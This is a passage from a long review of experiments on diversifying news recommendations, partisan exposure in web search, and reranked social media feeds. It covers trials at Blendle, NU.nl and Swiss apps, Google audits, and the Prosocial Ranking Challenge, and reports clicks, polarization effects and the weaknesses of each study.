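|---|---|---|
| Problem | Title and first one or two paragraphs | Different mixes of 1,000 possible topics |
| Causes | Middle paragraphs | Different subject categories |
| Moral judgement | Middle paragraphs | Different sentiment about the same subject |
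| Remedy | Last one or two paragraphs | Suggestions in different subject categories |

The distance between two articles is a weighted sum of the four differences. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) then uses this distance to measure how closely an article resembles those already on the list.

This rule may have done little to vary opinions. Only the moral-judgement part compares what two writers think of the same thing, and the researchers gave it a weight of 0.1 on every topic, the lowest they allowed. They had chosen the weights that did best on an existing diversity measure, which compares articles by topic. The remedy part has a similar weakness, because an article calling for compulsory face masks and one calling for abolishing them would probably fall into the same subject category and so count as proposing the same thing. Mulder and colleagues themselves want a better measure that separates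 viewpoint from topic.

### What Blendle's readers clicked

For the trial, the researchers randomly split 2,076 users into two groups. All of them had clicked at least four recommendations in the previous two weeks, so they were more interested in recommendations than most readers. Over two weeks, three recommended opinion pieces appeared below each of 24 featured articles, 18 of which were about the coronavirus. One group's recommendations came from MMR with λ = 1 (relevance only) and the other's from MMR with λ = 0 (diversity only), although all the candidates were on the featured article's topic.

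| Clicks per reader who finished the featured article | Relevance only | Diversified | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the set of three | 0.31 | 0.25 | Yes |
| On each recommended article | 0.11 | 0.087 | No |

Readers in the two groups were about equally likely to finish a recommendation they had opened, and about equally likely to mark it as a favourite.

Mulder and colleagues call the two groups' reading behaviour largely comparable, which seems generous. Clicks fell by about a fifth on both measures, and the second drop probably missed significance because the data for single articles are noisier. A fifth is still a modest loss for a list that ignores relevance. A λ of 0.7 might have reduced clicks much less, but the trial didn't test intermediate values. An earlier experiment with 15 people, which the researchers cite, had a similar result, with about two-thirds preferring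 a follow-up article from the relevance-only list to one from a diversified list.

In the tests before the trial, ignoring relevance also reduced the number of publishers in the lists, because the rule kept choosing the same few unusual articles. A system that maximizes the variety of content can therefore reduce the variety of sources.

Presentation seemed to matter more for the diversified recommendations. Readers who received them opened articles with a thumbnail image 3.1% more often than articles without one. They also clicked more on articles that displayed more hearts, Blendle's count of users who had marked the article as a favourite (a correlation of 0.57). Neither pattern was significant in the relevance-only group. One possible explanation is that readers look for other reasons to open an article when its relevance is less obvious. But the researchers didn't assign images or hearts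 at random, and articles with more hearts may simply be better. A result that is significant in only one group also doesn't show that the groups differ.

In *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026) sent 120 American readers daily newsletters of Associated Press articles for five weeks. One version followed each reader's favourite topics. A second also re-ranked articles to bring its mix of domestic and world news closer to the agency's output that day. In a third, a language model rewrote the headlines and summaries of the added articles to connect them with the reader's interests.

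Re-ranking widened the range of articles people saw and read. The rewriting had mixed results, and worked better when it linked an article to a particular story the person had already read than when it appealed to a general interest. In one serious failure during a pilot, the model presented the death of Virginia Giuffre and a change of leadership at 7-Eleven as two stories of "determination". The trial varied geography, so it did not directly test whether readers would accept opposing political views. A headline rewritten to attract partisans could also easily misrepresent the article.

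### More clicks on a large news site

On the Dutch news site NU.nl, one kind of diversification increased clicks. In *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) divided the site's users into four equal groups for two weeks in January 2025. The first group got the most relevant articles. For the second, the system took articles in turn from the site's six sections, such as sport and economy.

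For the other two groups, the system started with twice as many relevant articles as it needed. It then repeatedly removed the article most similar to the others until the list was the right length. It measured similarity using embeddings from BERT, a language model, for one group and weighted word counts for the other.

| Method | Average similarity within a list | Most common number of sections in the top five | Click-through rate |
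|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.17 | 2 | 11.61% |
| Interleaving sections | 0.16 | 5 | 10.74% |
| Removal by word counts | 0.13 | 2 | 11.62% |
| Removal by BERT embeddings | 0.11 | 3 | 11.91% |

The BERT version raised the click-through rate by 0.3 percentage points, or 2.6%. The effect on any one reader is small, but the recommendation lists get more than 190,000 clicks a day, so showing everyone the diversified lists would add about 5,000 clicks a day.

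This is probably because a list of five similar articles gives a reader only one real choice. If all five are about football and the reader isn't in the mood for it, there is nothing else to click. Football also lost more places than any other subject. Interleaving went too far in the other direction by filling places with articles from sections the reader had shown little interest in.

These results don't show that readers would welcome opposing political views. Verachtert and colleagues varied subject and wording, and the extra clicks may have gone to other subjects that readers already liked. In the two Dutch trials, the Blendle rule ignored relevance, while the NU.nl system chose only from highly relevant articles. This difference alone could explain why clicks fell in one trial and rose in the other, so the trials don't establish that readers like varied subjects and dislike varied opinions.

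The NU.nl result weakens a commercial objection to diversification. A publisher can remove near-duplicates from a pool of relevant articles without losing clicks, and the removal step took only 50 to 75 milliseconds. A political quota might still lose clicks, because it can force the system to choose articles much further down the relevance ranking.

### Variety that readers don't notice

In March 2025, NU.nl surveyed users of its personalized page about their recommendations. The survey drew 182 responses during a week of BERT-diversified lists and 184 during the following week of ordinary lists. On a five-point scale, the diversified lists scored higher for relevance (3.69 against 3.38) but slightly lower for variety (3.48 against 3.67), though the difference in variety could be chance. These scores give no sign that people noticed the added variety. Neither comparison is strong, because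 only about 1.5% of those who got the survey replied and the news differed between the two weeks.

A political experiment in Switzerland had a similar result. For *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues built an app that combined articles from six Swiss outlets and hid which outlet each came from. They analysed data from 151 people who used it for five weeks. Of these, 28 got a mix from across the political spectrum with slightly more from the centre, 35 got articles that matched their own politics, and 88 got the newest articles first.

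The researchers labelled articles by the political positions of their readers. Each user answered more than 20 policy questions, which placed them on a left–right scale and a liberal–conservative scale. An article's label was the average position of the people who spent more than ten seconds on it, with a "like" counting three times as much as an ordinary reading. This method avoids having to judge the text, but the label may describe an article's audience better than its argument.

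The treatment changed what people read. The average distance between a reader's position and the articles they read was 0.21 in the matched group, 0.35 in the newest-first group and 0.43 in the diverse group. The three groups spent similar amounts of time in the app and found the news equally useful. They also gave similar answers when asked whether the app covered several political opinions. This may be partly because the newest-first lists were already fairly mixed, so the diverse lists were only slightly more so.

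*Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences?* reports an experiment with 208 Flemish adults, who noticed when the diversity of viewpoints in news was high but not when it was low. They also found one-sided articles more credible if the viewpoint matched their own. Readers who can't tell that a list is one-sided are unlikely to ask for a better one, which suggests that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a recommender is balanced.

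### Tolerance, knowledge and polarization

After the five weeks, Heitz and colleagues asked users how much they agreed with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views". They report that the diverse group was more tolerant than the newest-first group, especially among conservatives. Being in the diverse group explained about 10% of the variation in answers that the other factors did not explain, which would be a large effect for a news app.

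That figure is misleading on its own, because the statistical model lets the effect vary with the reader's politics. On the five-point answer scale, the estimated effect of diverse news is

$$\text{effect} = 1.443 - 2.567 \times L$$

where L runs from 0 for the most conservative reader to 1 for the most liberal. This gives a gain of 1.44 points for the most conservative reader, a gain of 0.16 for someone in the middle, and a loss of 1.12 for the most liberal reader. Taken literally, diverse news made conservatives more tolerant and liberals less so, which is a long way from the paper's conclusion that it can have a "depolarizing capacity".

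Neither end of this estimate is reliable, because only 28 people got the diverse lists. The researchers also measured tolerance only at the end, so the groups may have differed from the start. Diverse news had no detectable effect on how much people thought they knew about politics or how often they took part in it.

The same team found clearer signs of learning in a later trial during a state election in Lower Saxony, Germany. They divided 143 readers between an app that showed news as published and one that gave priority to news about small parties. *When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that readers of the second version saw more about small parties and read more about several of them, including the Greens. The groups also differed in their knowledge of the Liberals and the far right, but not in their party preferences. They differed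 in how many voted for the Social Democrats, but the researchers found that this was related to readers' party preferences, not to the version of the app.

In *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2023) describe the gain as greater knowledge of small parties' candidates. They add that reading intensively about a party can change the direction of people's attitudes towards its issues. The second finding is weaker because readers chose how much to read, and those who read a lot about a party may already have been open to it.

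Two larger experiments suggest that balanced news affects different people in opposite ways. In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave news about migration to 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. One recommender favoured articles that suited the user's politics, another offered a politically balanced selection, and a control group got random articles. In both countries, the politically matched articles pushed moderates further apart on the issues but did not increase affective polarization.

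In Germany, the balanced articles reduced affective polarization among moderates and increased it among people with extreme views. The average effect across a whole population could therefore be close to zero even if the articles affected many people, and the readers whom designers most want to reach may react worst. This pattern did not appear in the American data, so it may depend on the country or be a chance result.

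*It ain't easy* (2025) reports an experiment with 715 people that varied how many alternative voices appeared in the news and how strongly its language encouraged action. After a single session, diversity had at best very small effects on tolerance, support for policies and political participation, and extreme diversification may have made readers less satisfied. Five weeks of varied news might do more than one session, but the large effect found in Switzerland comes from so few people that the true effect is probably much smaller. Experiments on social platforms, some with many thousands of users, are a stronger test of effects on attitudes.

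### Changing only the order

A system can change which viewpoint comes first without changing the set of articles. In 2026, Sergaš, Tkalčič and Ferwerda tested this in *Evaluating Depolarization-Oriented News Ranking Strategies Using LLM-Generated Articles*. They used five articles on gun laws, written by GPT-4, that ranged from strong support for gun freedom to strong support for gun control. Some people read articles that moved gradually from one side to the other. Others read articles that alternated between the two sides, or an opposing article placed between agreeable ones.

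The researchers recruited 100 people and kept the 90 who answered at least four of five comprehension questions correctly. None of the orderings detectably changed participants' positions on gun laws or their feelings about either side's supporters.

The experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Most participants favoured gun control, and the researchers assigned orders according to people's initial views, so the seven groups ranged from one person to 29. The paper also shows the "random" baseline as a single fixed order, so it doesn't represent random ordering in general.

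The experiment also had everyone read all five articles, whereas order matters in a real list mainly because few people reach the end. It therefore tested whether the sequence itself persuades people, and provides almost no evidence about the effect of moving an opposing article from ninth place to second in a news feed.

### Would readers use a slider to read more widely?

DiversiNews has a slider for λ, so it widens people's reading only if they want it to. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of whether they would. In late 2021, the researchers recruited 102 American voters through a website for paid online tasks. Each participant voted articles up or down until they had rated 30, which took about an hour. Half also had two sliders for each of 11 political topics, one for how liberal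 or conservative the articles should be and one for how many articles they wanted.

A model of what each person liked, trained on votes, supplied 40% of an article's score. The other 60% came from how well the article matched the person's political position and interests on each topic. People set their positions and interests in a questionnaire at the start and could change them with the sliders.

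The researchers then examined the 200 highest-ranked articles for each person, using outlet ratings from −2 (left) to 2 (right). "Extremeness" is the average distance of the ratings from 0. Diversity is

$$\text{Diversity}=\frac{-\sum_{l=-2}^{2}p_l\log p_l}{\log 5}$$

where p<sub>l</sub> is the share of articles with rating l. It is 0 if every article has the same rating and 1 if the five ratings are equally common. A list of only centrist articles has an extremeness of 0 and a diversity of 0. A list split evenly between −2 and 2 has an extremeness of 2 and a diversity of 0.43. People can therefore make their news less extreme and less diverse at the same time, and many did:

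| Change from start to end | Votes only | Votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Extremeness, the third who started with the least extreme lists | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Diversity, everyone | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Diversity, the third who started with the most diverse lists | −0.24 | −0.37 |

Sliders helped people with partisan lists move towards the centre, while those with moderate lists moved slightly away from it. Many may have wanted something in between. The differences between the two groups are uncertain because none meets the stricter significance threshold that accounts for the number of tests. The overall loss of diversity does meet that threshold in both groups.

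These results are only indirect evidence against the idea that people would use a λ slider to read more widely. The experiment's sliders set a political position rather than a range, so nobody could ask for both liberal and conservative articles about taxes. The sliders also didn't cause the overall narrowing, which was just as large without them. The results do suggest that people with more control don't necessarily use it to reverse the narrowing that their own votes produce. People might use sliders even less in everyday reading, because the experiment sent them to the slider page after every five articles.

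Showing readers a chart of the articles' political ratings might be more useful than giving them sliders. At the end of the session, people in the votes-only group tended to agree that they had seen politically diverse articles. Liu and colleagues then showed them a chart of the articles' ratings, and their agreement fell substantially. DiversiNews already displays such a chart beside its list. However, information alone may not change what people choose. The group with sliders reported enjoying the system less, possibly because it took more effort to use.

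People want more from their news than opposing opinions. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) ran large field experiments with an app that lets users change how an article covers an event, for instance by making it simpler or less opinionated. A significant minority wanted news that matched their politics, but most wanted more facts and less opinion, and this preference lasted. Such readers might well prefer one neutral report on the tariffs to five editorials from each side.

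A λ slider would therefore probably appeal most to people who already want variety, and the default setting would determine what everyone else sees. A moderately diverse default seems better for a news app, since readers in Switzerland used the diverse lists as much as the other lists.

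## Partisan exposure in web search

Unlike a news app, which picks articles before its readers ask for anything, a search engine responds to a query. Someone who types "why tariffs hurt the economy" has already influenced the results. If this person reads only articles against the tariffs, the cause could be the engine's ranking, the wording of the query or the person's choice of what to click. Re-ranking directly changes only the first of these.

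### What Google showed people and what they clicked

The most direct comparison of these causes comes from a study published in *Nature* in 2023. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) describe the study in its preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. Around the 2018 and 2020 elections, American volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results that appeared on their screens. The researchers also collected records of the sites people visited, so they could compare exposure (the links Google showed) with follows (sites visited within a minute of seeing the results) and overall engagement (all sites visited, by any route).

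They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. For each page of results they averaged these scores, with more weight on the top results. The partisan gap is the difference between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

| Partisan gap | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
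| Overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in exposure was about as large as the difference between the Washington Post and the New York Times, and the gap in overall engagement equaled the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. The exposure figures come from 276 people and 105,327 pages of results in 2018, and from 459 people and 227,659 pages in 2020. The published version used fewer people, 275 in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Stening (2023) in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*.

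Follows are a better comparison than overall engagement for judging what people do with search results, because overall engagement includes visits that didn't come through Google, such as those of a reader who types in Fox News's address. The gap in exposure was 58% as large as the gap in follows in 2018 and 39% as large in 2020. These percentages are rough, because only the exposure scores give extra weight to top results. But they suggest that much of the gap in follows came from what people chose to click, and that some of it was already present in the results they saw.

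Queries probably explain much of that earlier sorting. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues accounted for the words in people's queries. Strong Republicans still followed links to sites that leaned further right than those independents followed, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats showed no similar difference from independents, so the evidence for selective clicking within Google comes mainly from strong Republicans.

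This is good evidence against filter bubbles in the narrow sense of results personalised by partisanship. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told Stening that in work going back to 2013 the team had never found Google strongly personalising results by partisanship. Areeb and colleagues' review of recommender systems did find evidence of filter bubbles, but those systems usually have no query and depend more on a person's history.

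Google may bring together readers who would otherwise use different sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured the variance in position among each news site's visitors. The variance averaged 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits. This doesn't show that individuals read more widely, because a site with a mixed audience can still have readers who each read news from only one side.

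Comparing partisans with each other also can't detect a slant that is present in everyone's results. *Novelty in News Search* cites some evidence of a modest left lean in Google's results, and evidence that fears of filter bubbles in search are overstated. Robertson and colleagues caution that a score of zero on their scale isn't necessarily neutral, so scores slightly below zero don't prove a left-wing bias.

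The scores also describe whole sites, so they miss variation in slant within outlets. The study covered only desktop computers and the first page of results.

### Two audits of engines and queries

An audit automatically sends the same queries to several search engines. It can separate the effect of the engine from that of the query, but it provides no evidence about real users.

Poudel and Weninger (2025), in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, took 57 debate topics from ProCon.org and searched for each topic alone, with "Biden" added and with "Trump" added. They collected results from the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo within ten hours in September 2024 and analysed up to 20 results per query. They scored political leaning from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right), using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of outlets.

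Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning sources than Google. Adding "Trump" to a query moved the results to the left on all three engines, while adding "Biden" made no significant difference. An outlet's leaning had no measurable relationship with its position in the list.

Poudel and Weninger suggest that the engines may be counteracting the slant of the query, or that left-leaning outlets may write more about Trump. The second explanation seems likelier, since it only requires the engine to match words. The researchers also conclude that politically worded queries can reinforce ideological divides, which fits poorly with this result, since a Trump supporter who added Trump's name to a query would have seen more left-leaning outlets. As they acknowledge, a query about Trump also doesn't reveal the user's politics.

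For *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*, Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) worked with local specialists to write neutral queries such as "gay rights" and negative ones such as "gay agenda". They sent these to Google, Bing, the Russian engine Yandex and the small British engine Mojeek between April and June 2024. Each search used a fresh browser session without an account, to exclude personalisation. The analysis covers 561,317 results from Britain, France and Germany. The company NewsGuard supplied the political labels (left-leaning, right-leaning or no political orientation) and a credibility score from 0 to 100.

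Bing averaged 0.1 first-page results from sites that scored below 60 for credibility, compared with 0.3 for Google, 1.9 for Yandex and 2.9 for Mojeek. Yandex and Mojeek also returned more right-leaning sites when the query was negative, while the results from Google and Bing changed little.

Rönnback and colleagues conclude that the choice of engine matters far more than the query. That depends on the measure. These are the shares of results from sites that NewsGuard had flagged for disinformation, for queries about topics:

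| Engine | Neutral queries | Negative queries |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Mojeek | 3% | 9% |
| Yandex | 2% | 14% |

The engines differ by at most three percentage points for neutral queries, and most of the difference between Google and Yandex appears only when the query is hostile. Wording had less effect on the researchers' main measure, the share of results that were both politically slanted and low in credibility. Hostile wording raised that share from about 13% to 16% on Mojeek and Yandex.

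The choice of engine also can't explain many of the differences between people in countries where more than 90% of searches go through Google.

Rönnback and colleagues found no consistent political skew by position in the first ten results for queries about topics. Results for queries about individuals, such as anti-LGBTIQ+ campaigners, showed slight skews in some countries and engines but no general pattern. Neither audit therefore gives much reason to reorder the first page. If a page is one-sided, the cause is more likely to be the selection of results than their order.

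### The queries people write themselves

The auditors wrote their own queries, so they couldn't show how often people's beliefs affect what they type. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this as part of 21 studies. They asked 768 people what they believed about six subjects, including nuclear energy, crime rates and caffeine, and then what search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned.

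Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned one way. People's beliefs weakly predicted the direction, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. When another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, so beliefs still accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the terms. Only 8% said they had chosen a term to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant seems to be unintentional.

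The pattern also appears in real political searches. After the 2020 presidential election, people in states with a higher Republican vote share were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" than for the same phrases with Biden's name (correlation across states: 0.53). Correlations between state averages are often much higher than those between individuals, so this figure doesn't contradict the weaker ones.

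These findings are compatible with the small exposure gap that Robertson and colleagues measured, because beliefs influence queries only slightly. Scoring whole sites would also miss part of the effect if opposite queries returned different articles from the same newspapers.

### Do skewed results change opinions?

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who later led the Google study, named the "search engine manipulation effect" in 2015. They reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences towards the candidate the results favoured. Poudel and Weninger summarise the reported shift as more than 20%. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) attributes the effect to bias in the ranked list rather than the content of any particular document.

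A biased ranking can fill the first page with one side's arguments, or it can give one side the top places on a balanced page. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, point out that earlier experiments had a majority viewpoint on the first page, so either kind of bias could explain the results. To test order alone, they showed each of 364 participants, who all had mild views on their topic, ten results, five for and five against a position such as keeping zoos. The most biased order put all five results on one side first, and the least biased mixed the two sides throughout.

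The order of the search results made no detectable difference to how much people changed their minds. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if order had no effect as if it had one. The results as a whole did seem to matter, since 70% of participants moved by at least one point on a seven-point scale. Further analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the majority view among the results they examined. That finding is weaker because people chose which results to examine and may have chosen ones they already found convincing.

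The main test has a serious weakness because it measured the size of each person's change but not its direction. Suppose half the participants who see the mixed order move one point towards keeping zoos and half move one point away, while everyone who sees the biased order moves one point towards the side at the top. The average change is one point in both groups, so the test would show no difference even though the biased order had swayed everyone. The researchers chose this measure because half of the biased lists favoured each side, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Counting movement towards the favoured side as positive would have prevented this.

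Participants also behaved unlike ordinary searchers. They had to spend at least two minutes on the results, and about 15% clicked on each of the lower results, compared with about 3% for the tenth result in earlier research. The order of the results therefore had less influence than usual on what they read. Participants were also unevenly spread across topics, with more than half considering whether obesity is a disease and only nine considering zoos.

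### Narrow and broadened results

Leung and Urminsky changed which results people saw by randomly assigning them to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics and 1,658 people, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term, by amounts ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a check on caffeine, people who believed they had used different terms saw identical results, and their beliefs didn't differ, so the results had caused the effect rather than the wording of the task.

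In another study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

People didn't correct for this well by themselves. A second search didn't weaken the link between old and new beliefs, although this test had only 130 participants. When people were asked, before they searched, how the opposite term might have changed their views, the difference between the groups fell from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

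The researchers then built a search engine that could secretly broaden the results. One version alternated between Google's results for the person's own term and its results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who used this version finished with more positive beliefs about caffeine than those who saw only the results for their own term (4.72 against 4.22). Both groups rated their results about equally useful and relevant, though with 193 participants, the test could have missed a small loss of relevance.

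AI answers had similar effects. In one study, 774 people read ChatGPT 3.5's response to one of two opposite queries. Beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed between the two groups by about half a standard deviation, although the responses acknowledged the other side. In a later study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Those whose answer was written to cover several perspectives were more positive about ageing than those whose answer was written for relevance (3.98 against 3.40). The two kinds of answer got similar usefulness ratings.

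Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes broadened queries by itself, for example by turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". The effect of narrow queries about caffeine still appeared there too. Current systems may rewrite queries differently from these early ones.

The average belief can change without people who disagree moving closer together. In the most relevant test of whether they do, 751 people gave their views on caffeine before and after a search. Among those who chose their own search terms, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards. Among those who all searched for both benefits and risks, it predicted a 0.55-point difference. Broader results therefore reduced the influence of earlier beliefs by about a seventh.

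### Why the findings differ

Researchers found large effects when they changed which arguments people saw, but they found no effect when they changed only the order of results on a balanced page. This suggests that selection matters more than order, though Draws and colleagues could have missed an effect of order because of the weakness in their measure.

The studies also differ in their topics and participants. People rarely identify with a position on caffeine, and Draws and colleagues excluded highly politicised topics and anyone with strong views. Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects on polarised topics, where people are more likely to dismiss opposing evidence. Robertson and colleagues recruited many strong partisans but measured only what they saw and visited, so their study can't show whether search changes opinions. The experiments don't measure how often one-sided results occur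 in everyday use.

Changes in how people search don't always change their beliefs. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, confirmation bias affected how long some people spent on the results and how far down they clicked, but had no clear effect on how much their beliefs changed. Most of the experiments that did find changes asked for people's opinions right after the search, and those opinions may shift back after people see more results.

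### When clicks change the order

Clicks can also change what later users see if the engine ranks results by popularity. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied this effect with lists presented as search results. Each list had ten articles about one event, two from each of five political classes, with a left, centre or right label beside each headline. Participants clicked one article and could then say they would like or share it.

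The first experiment took place in 2025 with 432 people, who saw the articles in random order. An article was about 1.09 times as likely to get a click as an otherwise equal article one place lower, so an article in first place was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as an equal one in tenth. People preferred articles from their own political class. People at the two political extremes liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, while everyone else liked or shared between 30% and 40%.

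The researchers used these measurements to simulate a ranking that updates after every click. It keeps a separate popularity score for readers on the left, in the centre and on the right. Each click adds

$$\text{points} = (1+\eta h)(1-\gamma d)$$

to an article's score. Here h is 1 if the reader liked or shared the article and 0 otherwise, and η is the bonus for doing so. The value of d is 0 for the reader's own group and 1 for the other two groups. The degree of personalisation is γ, which runs from 0 (everyone gets the same ranking) to 1 (each group's ranking ignores the other groups).

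When likes and shares have a weight of η = 100, a click from a reader on the far left adds an average of about 51 points to the ranking for that reader's group, because half of those clicks come with a like or share. A click from a centrist or moderate adds between 31 and 41. Extreme readers therefore have more influence on the order that moderates see. In the simulations, raising either η or the personalisation parameter γ made the articles people clicked more extreme and moved the two sides further apart. Personalisation had the stronger effect on that distance.

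A second experiment tested the loop on 1,534 people. Some saw a shared ranking based only on clicks (η = 0, γ = 0), and others saw a personalised one with a large bonus for likes and shares (η = 100, γ = 1). By the end, the articles had these average positions, where 1 is the top:

| Ranking | Far left | Lean left | Centre | Lean right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
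| Personalised, left readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centre readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Under the personalised ranking, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20% among both left- and right-leaning readers, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. The articles people clicked became more extreme on all four topics, though the increase on climate change wasn't statistically significant. The experiment changed both settings at once, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It also ran only three rankings for each topic and setting, and the clicks within a ranking depend on one another, so the significance tests are less certain than the number of participants suggests.

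The loop can also favour the centre. The shared ranking put centrist articles at the top and right-leaning ones at the bottom, probably in part because the participants leaned slightly left. A popularity ranking without personalisation can therefore push a minority's views down the list for everyone, including that minority.

It's hard to say how strong this loop would be in a real search engine. Position seems to matter much more in ordinary searching than it did here, which would strengthen the loop. But personalisation by political group separated left and right the most, and Robertson and colleagues found little sign of that in Google.

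### The limits of re-ranking

Every list in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiments had two articles from each political class, so all the lists were equally diverse by measures that ignore order, such as pairwise spread or a quota for each class. Left-wing and right-wing readers still read different articles, and the gap widened as their clicks changed the order. To limit this feedback loop, a designer has to control the position of articles as well as the mix, for instance by using the rank-aware metrics developed for fair rankings or by not letting likes and shares affect the order of political results.

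Even complete control over the ranked results would leave much of the partisan sorting in place. If Google had shown strong Republicans and strong Democrats equally partisan news, and the gap in follows had shrunk by as much as the gap in exposure, the gap in follows would have fallen from 0.106 to 0.044 in 2018 and from 0.096 to 0.059 in 2020. This estimate is generous because people who see fewer of their preferred sites may search again or look harder for them. Re-ranking would also not affect visits that don't begin with a search.

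The case for changing search results is stronger for people who want an answer and happen to ask a one-sided question. Such people seem to be common, and they respond to broader results. But re-ranking can't add articles that the original query didn't retrieve, so the engine would need to run a second, broader query and combine the results, as Leung and Urminsky's engine did.

Broadening also needs a check on quality, since searching can make false stories more convincing. In one study in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, searching online raised the probability that people rated a story as true by 7.2 percentage points for true stories and 5.7 points for false or misleading ones. An engine that automatically broadened every query could add unreliable pages to accurate results.

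Leung and Urminsky found that 84% of 101 people were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. As with the λ slider, the default setting probably matters more than offering the option, because few people realise that their query leans one way. For policy questions, it seems better to show broad results by default and include an easy way to return to the original results. Committed partisans could still scroll past the added articles, and the evidence from Google suggests that many would.

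## Field experiments that changed social media feeds

A social media platform fills a user's feed with posts from friends, strangers and organisations each time they open it. The user doesn't type a query, so the wording of a question can't slant the results as it can in search. Researchers have changed these feeds for thousands of real users, often to test whether this reduces affective polarization. They usually measure it as the gap between a person's ratings of each party's supporters on a feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party's voters 75 and the other party's voters 35 has a gap of 40 degrees.

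### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of different rankings. The researchers held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents, chose three entries and added two rankings of their own. They tested these on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. A browser extension sent the posts each site had selected to the researchers' server, which reordered, replaced or added posts before users saw them. The control group's posts also passed through the server but were not changed.

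The effects below are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level. A negative number means less polarization in the third column and a worse experience in the fourth.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 |
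| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 credible news outlets with varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
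| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The first two rankings only reorder posts and comments. They use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which score a text for six constructive qualities and several destructive ones. Uprank Bridging sorts by the average of the six constructive scores. The version that also moves hostile posts down sorts by

$$\text{score} = \text{bridging} - \tfrac12\,\text{persuasion} - \tfrac12\,\text{toxicity}$$

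"Persuasion" means rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and scapegoating. Both rankings moved posts by an average of about 30% of the length of a batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50 from X. Only the ranking that penalized hostility had a significant effect on polarization, but the difference between the two rankings' effects could be due to chance.

### One and a half degrees

The polarization index combines the thermometer gap with a similar gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The index fell by 0.027 standard deviations when the researchers pooled all five rankings, as they had planned in advance. The thermometer gap alone fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, which is significant only at the 10% level. About half of the fall in the index came from warmer feelings towards the other party and half from cooler feelings towards people's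 own.

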